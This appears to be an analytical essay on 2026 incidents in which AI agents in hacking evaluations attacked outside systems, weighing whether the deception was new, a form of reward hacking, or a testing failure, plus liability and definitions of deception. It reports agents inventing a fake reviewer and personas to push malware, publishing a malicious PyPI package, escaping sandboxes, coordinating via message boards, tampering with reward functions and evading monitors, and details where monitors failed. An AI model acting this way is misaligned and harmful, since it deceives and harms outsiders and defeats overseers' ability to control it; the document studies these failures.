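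The incidents didn't surprise everyone. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, counts deception and manipulation among the behaviours common to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places them at Level 2 of IST's own scale of loss-of-control risk. A predicted event can still be the first of its kind, so this doesn't refute AISI, but it does make it harder to argue that existing schemes have no place for such behaviour.

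Cotra, who is more alarmed than most, describes a change of degree. Six months earlier, a typical documented case of reward hacking involved one agent editing a test so it would pass, or opening an answer file it wasn't supposed to see. Cotra considers the Hugging Face attack far more severe, and thinks another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate agents to try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. This describes a known behaviour getting worse very quickly, which is alarming even without a new category.

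But Cotra also gives a reason to single deception out. Investigators could piece together what the agents had done largely because the agents were "really not trying very hard to be sneaky". Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden their actions better if they had tried as hard to fool humans as they did to fool the scorer. An agent that hacks openly leaves evidence of how often it does so. If agents learn to deceive investigators, the records that evaluators use to measure every other kind of misbehaviour also become less reliable.

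## The case that it is a known failure in a more severe form

AI systems were cheating at their tasks long before July 2026, and an agent that looks for any way past an obstacle will eventually encounter a person who is in its way. If that fully explains the campaign against the open-source maintainer, it was a more severe form of an old failure and needs no category of its own. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, attributes the campaign to reward hacking, and the security expert Bruce Schneier attributes it to loopholes in the agent's instructions. Anthropic attributes similar incidents in its own tests to two faults it had already recorded in earlier models.

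### Reward hacking

Reward hacking arises because developers train a system by rewarding good results, but can only reward what they can measure, such as a passed test or a captured flag. When a person does the measuring, reward hacking can amount to fooling that person. In a case OpenAI described in 2017, people trained a simulated robot to grasp an object by judging videos of its attempts. The robot learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to have a grip. It had no concept of the people watching, but training had favoured whatever looked right to them.

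In Scientific American, Mitchell traces the July behaviour to this older problem. Developers had built agents to find ways to exploit software, and evaluators put them in flawed or deliberately permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. Mitchell objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it can hide the human decisions that made the incident possible. She is more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to cause harm.

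The explanation fits the July run fairly well. If the attack had produced the flag, the test would have recorded a success, though not the kind AISI wanted to measure. Manipulating people is also an ordinary part of hacking. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, often send fake emails to staff. But they agree with the client beforehand on whom they may deceive, and a competent tester wouldn't write to strangers at an unrelated project. Mitchell's remark explains why the agent attacked something, but not why it answered a public warning with an invented reviewer, unless we add that it treated a suspicious human as another obstacle.

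### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA

The best-known precedent comes from tests of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, was testing what an early version could do with some money and human help. One task required solving a CAPTCHA. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The experimenters had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

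OpenAI's published summary was short, and many news reports made it sound as if the model had planned and carried out the whole thing alone. Mitchell examined the evaluators' fuller notes in her newsletter in 2023. She pointed out that an experimenter had suggested TaskRabbit to the model, and that a person had to carry out its steps because GPT-4 could not use the web itself. She concluded that it had received much more guidance than the summary or the press coverage implied. However, the model came up with the lie itself, as nobody had told it to hide what it was.

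Mitchell's 2023 objections mostly don't apply to the July run. The agent in AISI's test chose its own target, opened its own accounts and worked for more than a day without help. GPT-4 told one lie in answer to a direct question, and the worker was misled about who the customer was but lost little else. The agent in July prepared several identities and used them to press for malware to be accepted.

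Still, the earlier case counts against AISI's remark that this kind of goal-directed deception had until recently been "largely theoretical". More than three years earlier, a model had deceived a real person because the lie helped with its task. This does not affect AISI's narrower claim about severity. In the later case, the model could do more without a person's help and its lies could cause more damage, roughly as one would expect if an old failure had grown with the models' abilities.

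### Loopholes in the instructions

AISI published the exact prompt it gave the agents, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done when they reported their own incidents. After reading it in August 2026, Bruce Schneier concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had apparently broken no rules but had found loopholes in them. He calls this "genie behavior", after the folk tales in which a genie grants a wish exactly as worded, with results the wisher never wanted.

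Whether the agents broke a rule depends on how one reads a list of permitted targets. On a strict reading, the list put everything else off limits, including other people's software projects. Schneier's reading holds only if the instructions allowed whatever they didn't forbid. It has some support, since AISI acknowledges that no instruction ruled out social engineering. The agents did break GitHub's terms of service, but the testers didn't set those rules.

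If loopholes are the problem, clearer wording should help, and Anthropic has some evidence on this from one of its own incidents. It replayed Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and added an instruction not to interact with any system the task hadn't named. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the instruction was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity came after the instruction. Without the instruction, it never stopped. Clear wording therefore made a large difference, but the effect faded quickly, whereas a system that merely took its instructions too literally should have kept obeying. Schneier's account probably explains part of what went wrong but doesn't address how well a model keeps following a rule it has understood.

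A commenter on Schneier's post argued, more pessimistically, that as models get better at achieving goals, they also get better at exploiting badly specified ones. If so, equally careless prompts could lead to worse incidents with each generation of models, without any new cause.

The comparison with a genie is also misleading about who gets hurt. In the stories, the person who suffers is usually the one who worded the wish badly and could have been more careful, but the maintainers in July had no say in AISI's prompt.

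### Four incidents at Anthropic

In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic makes the fullest argument that such behaviour is already familiar. The assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to the systems of real outside organisations during hacking tests. The same outside partner had built all the test environments. In each case, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and the prompt did not specify which systems were in scope.

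- Mythos 5 read in the fictional target company's documents that staff should install a certain Python package, which did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which programmers get most Python software. To register, it needed an email address, and for that it tried to get a phone number, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, probably all of them scanners belonging to security companies. One leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to enter that company's live database.
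- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target and came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked the company in four separate runs. In the most aggressive one it downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It decided that the internet it could reach was a replica, took neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets, and broke into one. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company.
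- An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times in the course of the run, but the command for doing so didn't work. It also gained administrator access to an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information.

Anthropic found the first three cases by reviewing about 141,000 test runs and the fourth in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious.

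Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. The models had been wrong about their situation, arguably with good reason. Anthropic withdrew this assessment in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude said it believed.

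Anthropic now sees two faults. The first is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Anthropic's August post and AISI both call this motivated reasoning. The second is recklessness, a tendency to keep working at a task even when doing so could cause harm. Anthropic had reported both before. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 had reasoned its way into fixing prices after describing the practice as unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running processes for users' credentials. The company calls the four incidents more severe than anything in its earlier reports but denies that they represent "a new kind of misalignment". Its reasons are that each incident involved a single copy of a model pursuing its assigned task, and that it found no coordination between agents, no other goals and no attempts to evade oversight.

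This argument is stronger than it may look because it separates what failed from the form the failure took. The agents' restraint failed in all four incidents, and the form depended on the obstacle the agent met. PyPI required an email address, so Mythos 5 spent hours trying to get one. GitHub projects have maintainers, so in AISI's test the same model tried to win over a maintainer. In three of Anthropic's four cases, the agent had also failed at or lost its original target before it targeted outsiders. The same was true of the worst of the July runs at AISI.

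Anthropic also found milder versions in training. An automated classifier flagged biased reasoning in about 2–4% of the training episodes it checked across five models, most often an argument that nobody would test for a violation. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the website or program was simulated. Models submitted made-up personal details on application forms in some of these episodes, which looks like a smaller-scale version of the July personas. However, the sites in training were simulated, and no person was deceived.

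### Whether the verdict covers AISI's test

Anthropic explicitly excluded the AISI incident from its September assessment, and some of its reasons for denying that anything new had happened apply less well to that incident. Anthropic found that Claude "never attempted to conceal evidence of its actions" in the four incidents it assessed, but in AISI's test the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and invented a reviewer to vouch for it. Anthropic also found no coordination between agents, whereas one of the agents at AISI left accounts and instructions for others to use.

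The contrast is a little weaker than it first seems. The agent in July hid its intentions from the maintainer and other GitHub users, but there is no sign that it edited its record to mislead AISI, and Anthropic was mainly concerned with whether a model tried to escape its developers' oversight. The models in Anthropic's four incidents also had little reason to deceive anyone directly, because PyPI publishes packages without human approval of each one, and a model can get past a weak password without persuading anyone. The fact that they didn't invent reviewers is therefore weak evidence about whether they would have done so if they had needed a maintainer's approval.

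In a separate assessment of the AISI transcripts, published on 23 October, Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). That wording fits the view that this was a known fault in an extreme form, but it also makes dishonesty the main fault. Neither of the two faults named in September is dishonesty towards other people, and a model can be reckless without hiding what it is doing.

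AISI's investigation, published the same day, supports part of the September diagnosis. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that the evidence from the July run was consistent with motivated reasoning, and found similar problems to a lesser extent in other models. Their experiments on how Mythos 5 understood its situation, like Anthropic's, suggest that its claims to be in a simulation were poorly founded. If that is right, the July agent's behavior shared a cause with the attack on PyPI. That cause would explain why the July agent didn't stop, but not why it chose that particular way to continue.

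An outside check is still missing. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents, and METR is also due to review AISI's, but it does not appear to have published anything on the AISI transcripts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR released on 20 October, comes closest, but it is based solely on Anthropic's August risk report. For now, the verdict that nothing new happened rests on the work of Anthropic, which trained the models and has an interest in finding faults it already knows how to treat. Anthropic has at least published the full PyPI transcript, so others can check the most serious of its four cases.

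### Training a model to cheat

If reward hacking is the underlying cause, then training a model to cheat more should make it attack outsiders more. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports a test of this. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 of its real training environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards. Models had already cheated in some of these environments during real training runs, and reviewers had found that the others could be cheated. Anthropic normally tries to repair or remove such environments.

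The resulting model strongly pursued high scores and would do potentially harmful things to get them. The researchers then put it in simulations based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents, with another language model supplying the results of its actions. It broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated internal and third-party systems. In other tests it tampered with its own reward function, tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on making bioweapons, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The researchers also ran the hacking simulations on the model from before this training and on several of Anthropic's public models, and none behaved as badly.

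Anthropic reported in September that, in one of these simulations, a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 it had trained to cheat attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. Eight production models, including Mythos 5, never attacked it.

The comparison with the untrained version makes this good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can make it willing to attack outsiders. It doesn't establish that this happened to Mythos 5. The experiment used a high concentration of flawed environments. Mythos 5 also never attacked the simulated Hugging Face, which suggests that its problem was at least partly different. None of the results Anthropic lists involves inventing people, so the experiment supports a shared cause for the hacking of third parties better than it supports one for the deception.

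Some indirect evidence suggests that real training had similar defects. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also piling on caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April the company froze its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems, including opportunities to cheat and tasks that didn't work. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects remaining defects contributed to the incidents, but says cheating in training is not the only cause.

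The trouble with Mythos 5 may have come partly from leaving some environments out of its training. Anthropic had built a few environments with impossible tasks, which rewarded the model only for accepting that the task couldn't be done. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and another without them, and the second version was also penalized for asking unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it after alignment tests showed only a small decline. Anthropic now considers leaving out the environments a mistake. Researchers later continued training from a midway checkpoint with a wider set of alignment environments. The resulting model's reasoning averaged about 2.8 on a bias scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

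This looks very much like an ordinary engineering problem with a familiar kind of remedy, though it is less clear how well the remedy has worked so far. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training has improved or because they recognise that they are being tested.

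### What a shared cause would settle

If the deception in July came from the same faults as the earlier incidents, developers would have a good reason to work on those faults first. Anthropic believes that current training methods can probably correct them. But developers' existing safeguards might still not be enough.

Anthropic checked how its safeguards would have handled the three incidents it studied most closely. The hacking filters that it ships with its public models would have blocked all three, and the monitors it has since built to stop sandbox escapes as they happen also catch such behaviour reliably. Two safeguards that don't specifically target hacking or sandbox escapes did less well. One is a classifier that vets actions when the agent in its coding product works without constant approval. It would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Opus 4.7, but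 only 7% of those by the internal research model. The other, a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught the incidents involving Opus 4.7 and the research model but probably missed the PyPI attack. It flagged about 1% of the actions in that attack, because the model's stated reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. The company traces all three incidents to the same two faults, yet a safeguard that would have stopped one incident could fail on another. None of the incidents involved someone like the maintainer, who sees only what the agent posts and can't remove the misleading part.

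A known failure can still surprise a company about as badly as a new one if the company hasn't measured it. Anthropic had described biased reasoning in earlier reports, but it had not tracked the problem closely or measured it across training runs until this investigation. Its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

Severity can justify a separate category even where the cause is the same. Tropical storms and hurricanes form in the same way, but forecasters call a storm a hurricane above a certain wind speed because people need to prepare for it differently. A similar line for deception by agents might put GPT-4's excuse on one side and the July campaign on the other. It is hard to decide where to draw that line with only one clear case beyond it, and the answer would differ depending on whether severity was measured by the length of the deception, the number of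 invented people or the harm intended.

If evaluators filed the July campaign under deception and the attack by Opus 4.7 under hacking, they might overlook that both agents turned to outsiders after failing at their assigned target. But grouping the cases together also loses information. In September, Anthropic built a simulated hacking task to reproduce what had gone wrong in its own tests and AISI's. Anthropic counts faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system all as "severely harmful" actions, and reports the share of runs with at least one of them. A model could therefore stop hacking and start deceiving people without changing its score.

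## The case that the fault lies with the test and the people who ran it

AISI allowed the agents in its test to reach GitHub. Its staff chose the models, had the filters switched off, wrote the prompt and let the runs continue for up to three days without any system built to monitor them. On this view, it hardly matters whether the deception is a new class of risk or an old one. AISI connected a hacking agent to the internet without adequate controls, and invented reviewers were only one of the bad things that could have resulted.

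### Open internet access and disabled filters

Willison makes this case most bluntly. He was surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing, which limits the outside systems that agents can contact. Given that and the disabled filters, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". AISI's sandboxes protected only its own systems.

AISI's account supports much of this criticism. AISI says it already uses fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The timing makes this look worse, because AISI began its runs on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that its agents had hacked Hugging Face during a test. That left little time to redesign the evaluation, but AISI describes it as routine,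 so it could presumably have waited.

In AISI's defence, such settings were common among evaluators. Hobbhahn told Scientific American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", although he thinks purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Common practice is a weak defence if everyone was taking the same risk, as other testers seem to have been. Anthropic concluded from its own incidents that it had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment.

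OpenAI responded to AISI's findings by saying the tests took place under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use". It says much the same about the Hugging Face attack, where, according to its technical report, the agents lacked the safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. This is a fair warning against generalising from the tests, but it doesn't excuse whoever set the conditions, and in the Hugging Face case that was OpenAI.

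### The factors AISI listed

AISI's technical report names five factors that may have contributed, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI's shorter post groups its explanation under four headings: the agent's persistence, the difficulty of the task, open internet access without purpose-built monitoring, and the lack of specific instructions.

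Internet access was indispensable. Without it an agent could have invented any number of reviewers but had nobody to show them to.

The instructions also had gaps on social engineering and conduct on the public internet. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt. It also asks them to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if the connection unexpectedly works, whereas a false description leaves the agent to guess what the tester wanted. Better wording has limits, though, since Mythos 5 obeyed a scope instruction much less often after it had been working for a few turns.

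Tests of this kind encourage agents to persist, partly by design. If an agent gives up at the first obstacle, it scores badly and the evaluator learns little about what a determined attacker could do. Anthropic says that hacking evaluations push models to persist and work around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. With that many runs, even rare misbehaviour is likely to occur at least once.

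The misconfigured prompt is the clearest human mistake. According to a summary of the technical report on Schneier's blog, some runs on the harder range received the instructions for the other range. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that the prompt therefore marked the intended entry point as out of scope. An agent that believed its prompt would conclude that no permitted solution existed. If it didn't give up, the safest thing it could do was disobey the prompt and attack the machine AISI had accidentally put off limits.

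### Why unsolvable tasks push agents out of scope

The Hugging Face attack also stemmed from unsolvable tasks, on a much larger scale. ExploitGym contains 869 tasks, and its developers estimate that 30–40% are impossible, or roughly 260 to 350. The blogger abstatisticalconsulting points out in *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* that this estimate assumes the standard set-up, in which the target programs' normal security protections are off. If OpenAI turned them on, the impossible share was probably higher.

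The developers built the tasks from flaws found in real software, and some such flaws let an attacker crash a program but not take control of it. They say this in their paper, so OpenAI could have known about the problem before it launched tens of thousands of agents.

An agent given an impossible task can run out of legitimate approaches while it still has time and budget left, and everything it hasn't tried is then either hopeless or forbidden. If its training rewarded success and seldom rewarded admitting defeat, it is likely to try the forbidden routes. METR adds a reason specific to ExploitGym, which is that its tasks concern flaws in existing software, so agents often think of downloading another version or looking up attack instructions online. That drew them towards the internal package store, which they then used to reach the internet.

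OpenAI's technical report traces the earlier history to tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After a long search for a solution, the agent tried to get online by attacking the package store. The attack failed, but the agent happened to leave a file there. On 12 May another agent, which needed a protein database file it could not reach, deliberately left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and these notes became the first message board.

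AISI and Anthropic both now want evaluators to check that a task is solvable before they run it. That check would have caught AISI's faulty prompt, but it is harder to do for a collection like ExploitGym, because proving that nobody can exploit a particular flaw may take longer than running the test.

### Alarms that nobody acted on

Ciaran Martin distinguishes the summer's incidents by how each agent got online, but he sees one failure in all of them. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American.

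This fits AISI and mostly fits Anthropic, which watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the earliest of the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July happened in April, and that the affected organisations had not noticed anything either.

OpenAI's case is different because its staff received warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the store crashed, they found that the agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the store offline and blocked the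 weaknesses they knew about. The hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had regained internet access.

Martin's diagnosis is therefore incomplete for OpenAI, but correcting it strengthens the case against the people in charge. Monitoring only helps if someone is prepared to stop a test over the results. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

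### The runs that stayed in scope

The main objection to blaming the test is that 112 of the 122 runs stayed in scope with the same open internet access. AISI points out that the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour either, since agents with the right instructions sometimes went out of scope too. Mythos 5 went out of scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be odd if the set-up alone were responsible, though there were too few runs for this to be strong evidence. AISI's post doesn't give the number of runs with the faulty prompt, so we can't tell how much the mistake raised the rate.

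METR confirms that OpenAI's instructions clearly limited the agents to the specified flaw. Breaking into another company was therefore well outside the request, although Mitchell's remark about asking a system to hack might suggest that the agents were simply doing what they were told.

Both points show that the model contributed, but neither excuses the testers. Someone who plans to run an agent 122 times has to prepare for the worst run, and a typical run is a poor guide to how bad that will be. AISI accepts this, writing that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. Anthropic likewise describes its incidents as both a failure of operational security and two faults in the model.

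### Who could be liable

Martin is wary of passing new legislation after every incident. He thinks better monitoring and clearer civil liability may deal with the immediate failures in testing. He is firmer about the wider use of agents, saying that humans create them and give them tasks, "and so people have to take responsibility for that."

English law similarly gives AI systems no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, warns that this could lead to "liability gaps", where harm occurs and no person or company is liable. But Pinsent Masons reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal expert group, thinks people and businesses can be liable in a range of contexts for harm linked to their use of AI.

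In the July case, the obvious parties to hold responsible are AISI, which ran the agents and chose the settings, and Anthropic, which trained Mythos 5 and let AISI use it without filters. In Lowenstein Sandler's view, breach of contract may be the most immediate claim, because GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms. Such a claim would probably help GitHub more than the maintainers, who had no agreement with AISI.

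The maintainers would more naturally rely on negligence, for which they would have to show that someone owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused them harm. Saying that nobody had expected fake reviewers would be a weak defence. The Law Commission explains that a defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would come about, and that even a very small risk can count as foreseeable. Foreseeability was also harder to deny by the time AISI's runs began on 25 July, because two days earlier Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) had warned that the next organisation in OpenAI's position might struggle to plead ignorance. A defendant who took all reasonable precautions would still escape liability. The bigger obstacle for the maintainers is the lack of harm, since courts rarely award damages in negligence for lost time and annoyance alone.

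American claimants may face a similar task. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, on AI makers if they see the technology as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while standards of reasonable care are still emerging. Another law professor, Anat Lior, thinks claimants could still win even though AI is opaque. If a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, a court may infer fault without examining the software. Lior would often hold the developer mainly responsible, but would assign some responsibility to companies that host or deploy the model if their choices contributed to the harm. AISI's decision to allow open internet access looks like such a choice.

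### Laws that look for intent

Criminal law fits less well, because a person commits an offence under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 only if they intend to secure unauthorised access. The law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that anyone at OpenAI had that intent, and thinks the law may not cover someone who carelessly releases a dangerous system.

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, raises the same problem. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could face liability under it when the "actor" is an autonomous agent. Law firms cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* say no court has yet decided how to determine intent in such a case. On 5 August an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a claim under the Act against Perplexity, whose AI agents had covertly accessed Amazon customers'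 accounts. But those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling doesn't settle how the Act applies when no human wanted the access.

For deception, the Law Commission offers an example close to the July campaign. A company lets an AI system write to investors, and the system learns that false statements persuade more of them to sign. No employee reads the messages. The relevant offence requires the maker of a statement to know it is false or be reckless about whether it is true. The court must apply that requirement to the company, not the AI system. The company did not know of any particular lie, so prosecutors would have to show that it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. If they failed, nobody would be guilty even though the investors had been misled. The Commission doesn't assume that such a gap in liability needs filling, since people also cause plenty of harm without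 being liable for it.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that what the agent believed may affect how investigators judge foreseeability and supervision, but does not by itself resolve any legal test of intent.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, largely avoids the problem by focusing on the company's conduct. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state calls OpenAI a public nuisance for knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and calls its promises about safety deceptive. The complaint cites models that try to deceive their monitors as evidence of what OpenAI built. It also alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues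 OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

Two days after California sued, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report lists liability, redress and enforceable containment among the gaps in Britain's regulation of AI.

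### Responsibility and the kind of behaviour

AISI could be fully answerable for what happened in July, and Mythos 5 could still be more inclined than other models to deceive people. When a dog bites someone, the owner may have to pay whatever the reason, but a trainer still needs to know whether the dog was frightened or guarding its food, because the remedy is different. Tighter network controls could have stopped the campaign without anyone understanding why the agent started it, but they would not have changed the model, which other organisations also use.

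Whether the behaviour was new affects who is at fault, because it affects how foreseeable the behaviour was. The people who ran the tests had more reason to expect and guard against a familiar fault, so they have a better excuse if the behaviour was new. AISI therefore has some interest in calling it new, while Anthropic's statement that it had described these faults before could count against the company in a negligence case.

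## Whether the agent deceived anyone or thought it was in an exercise

There are two questions about what the agent in AISI's test believed. The first is whether it knew that no independent person stood behind the reviewer, a second GitHub account the agent used to vouch for its own code. The second is whether it knew that the maintainer was a real programmer with no part in the exercise. The agent could have known that it had made up the reviewer and still have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, much as a poker player who bluffs knows both that the hand is weak and that everyone at the table has agreed to play. Most definitions of deception depend on the first question, but the second matters more in judging how badly the agent behaved.

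### Three definitions applied to the false reviewer

Park and colleagues give the broadest definition, which is behavioural. They define AI deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" to achieve some goal other than truth. Shkolnikov (2026) notes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that Park and colleagues were interested in risk, so they did not require a system to have beliefs or goals of its own. Their examples include strategic play in games, flattery of users and people's malicious use of AI-written text.

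The reviewer account fits most of this definition. The comment falsely conveyed that a second person had read the code, and it was meant to get the code merged. But "systematic" suggests a pattern, and although the agent misrepresented itself repeatedly within the run, this was one run of 43. The word "inducement" also implies success, and no published account shows that anyone believed the reviewer was real. AISI describes the emails from the same campaign as "attempts to deceive", and strictly speaking the endorsement was also an attempt.

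The survey *AI Deception* gives a more formal definition, based on the study of animal signals. A sender emits a signal, a receiver forms a belief and acts reasonably on it, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. This definition is meant to presuppose no intention, but it requires the receiver's belief to differ from the sender's, so the sender must still have something that works like a belief. This condition is easy to meet for the reviewer account, because the agent controlled both accounts, wrote the comments for both, and used one to thank the other.

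Intent-based definitions are stricter. On the usual philosophical account, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Ward and colleagues put this into mathematical form, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates it with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows which, but its opponent does not. The signaller defends or retreats, and the opponent sees this and decides whether to attack. The opponent gains 1 by attacking a weak signaller or by leaving a strong one alone. The signaller gains 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

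In equilibrium the opponent attacks only a signaller that retreats. A weak signaller therefore gets 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends, and the opponent leaves it alone. The definitions then refer only to what the players do or would do:

- A player believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false. The opponent believes that the weak signaller is strong, because it holds back and would have attacked if it had seen the weakness.
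- A player intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. If the opponent were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 instead of 2. It defends in order to prevent the attack.
- A player deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other has a false belief, and the deceiver does not share that belief.

To apply the test of intention to the reviewer account, we ask whether the agent would have posted the endorsement if the maintainer had been certain to merge the code anyway. The order of events suggests it would not have, since it posted the endorsement only after someone had publicly called the code malware. The agent did not itself believe what it was trying to make the maintainer believe. The only missing element of deception is a false belief on the maintainer's part, so this too was attempted deception.

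This definition doesn't require the target to be human, or the deceiver to think the target is human. If the agent thought the maintainer was a scripted character who would approve code when persuaded, it still intended to change that character's decision with a falsehood. Its behavior would therefore meet the definition even if it believed everything was an exercise, though that belief would greatly change how much the deception should worry us.

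Shkolnikov wants evidence that a system produced an output because it would mislead someone. Suppose one coin flip decides whether a system trades on inside information and another decides whether it admits to doing so. A quarter of the time, the system will trade and hide it, even though nothing about the coins favours hiding it. Chance can produce a falsehood in a similar way in language models, which usually pick each word partly at random from those they score highly. Shkolnikov tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, on questions about records they could see. When the sampling settings allowed the false answer to be picked, about one sampled answer in five was false, and this sometimes happened even when the model had scored the true answer higher.

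The endorsement is unlikely to have happened by chance, because the agent had to set up an account, write the review, wait and then thank the reviewer. The remaining question is whether the prospect of misleading the maintainer made the difference. Shkolnikov tested a similar question in a simulated stock-trading firm, where a model had traded on a tip and then had to report to a manager. When the manager didn't already know about the tip, the models leaned more towards concealing it, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. An equivalent test for July would rerun the agent with a maintainer who already knows that both accounts belong to it. If the agent posted the endorsement just as often, misleading the maintainer was probably not the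 reason.

Even a positive result would not show where the strategy came from. In the trading experiment, giving a model a motive for concealment had much less effect than spelling out the tactic, which added a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Nobody spelled out a tactic in July, but a model can also learn tactics from the human frauds described in its training data. Shkolnikov argues that no existing experiment shows that a deceptive objective is the model's own, and makes the same point about the Hugging Face attack, where the task supplied the goal and the surrounding software kept the agents running. The strategy's origin matters for the philosophy of agency, but it is of little use to a maintainer to learn that the fake reviewer's tactics did not originate with the model.

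### What AISI found about the maintainer

AISI wrote in August that its analysis of the case involving the maintainer presented "a mixed picture". AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

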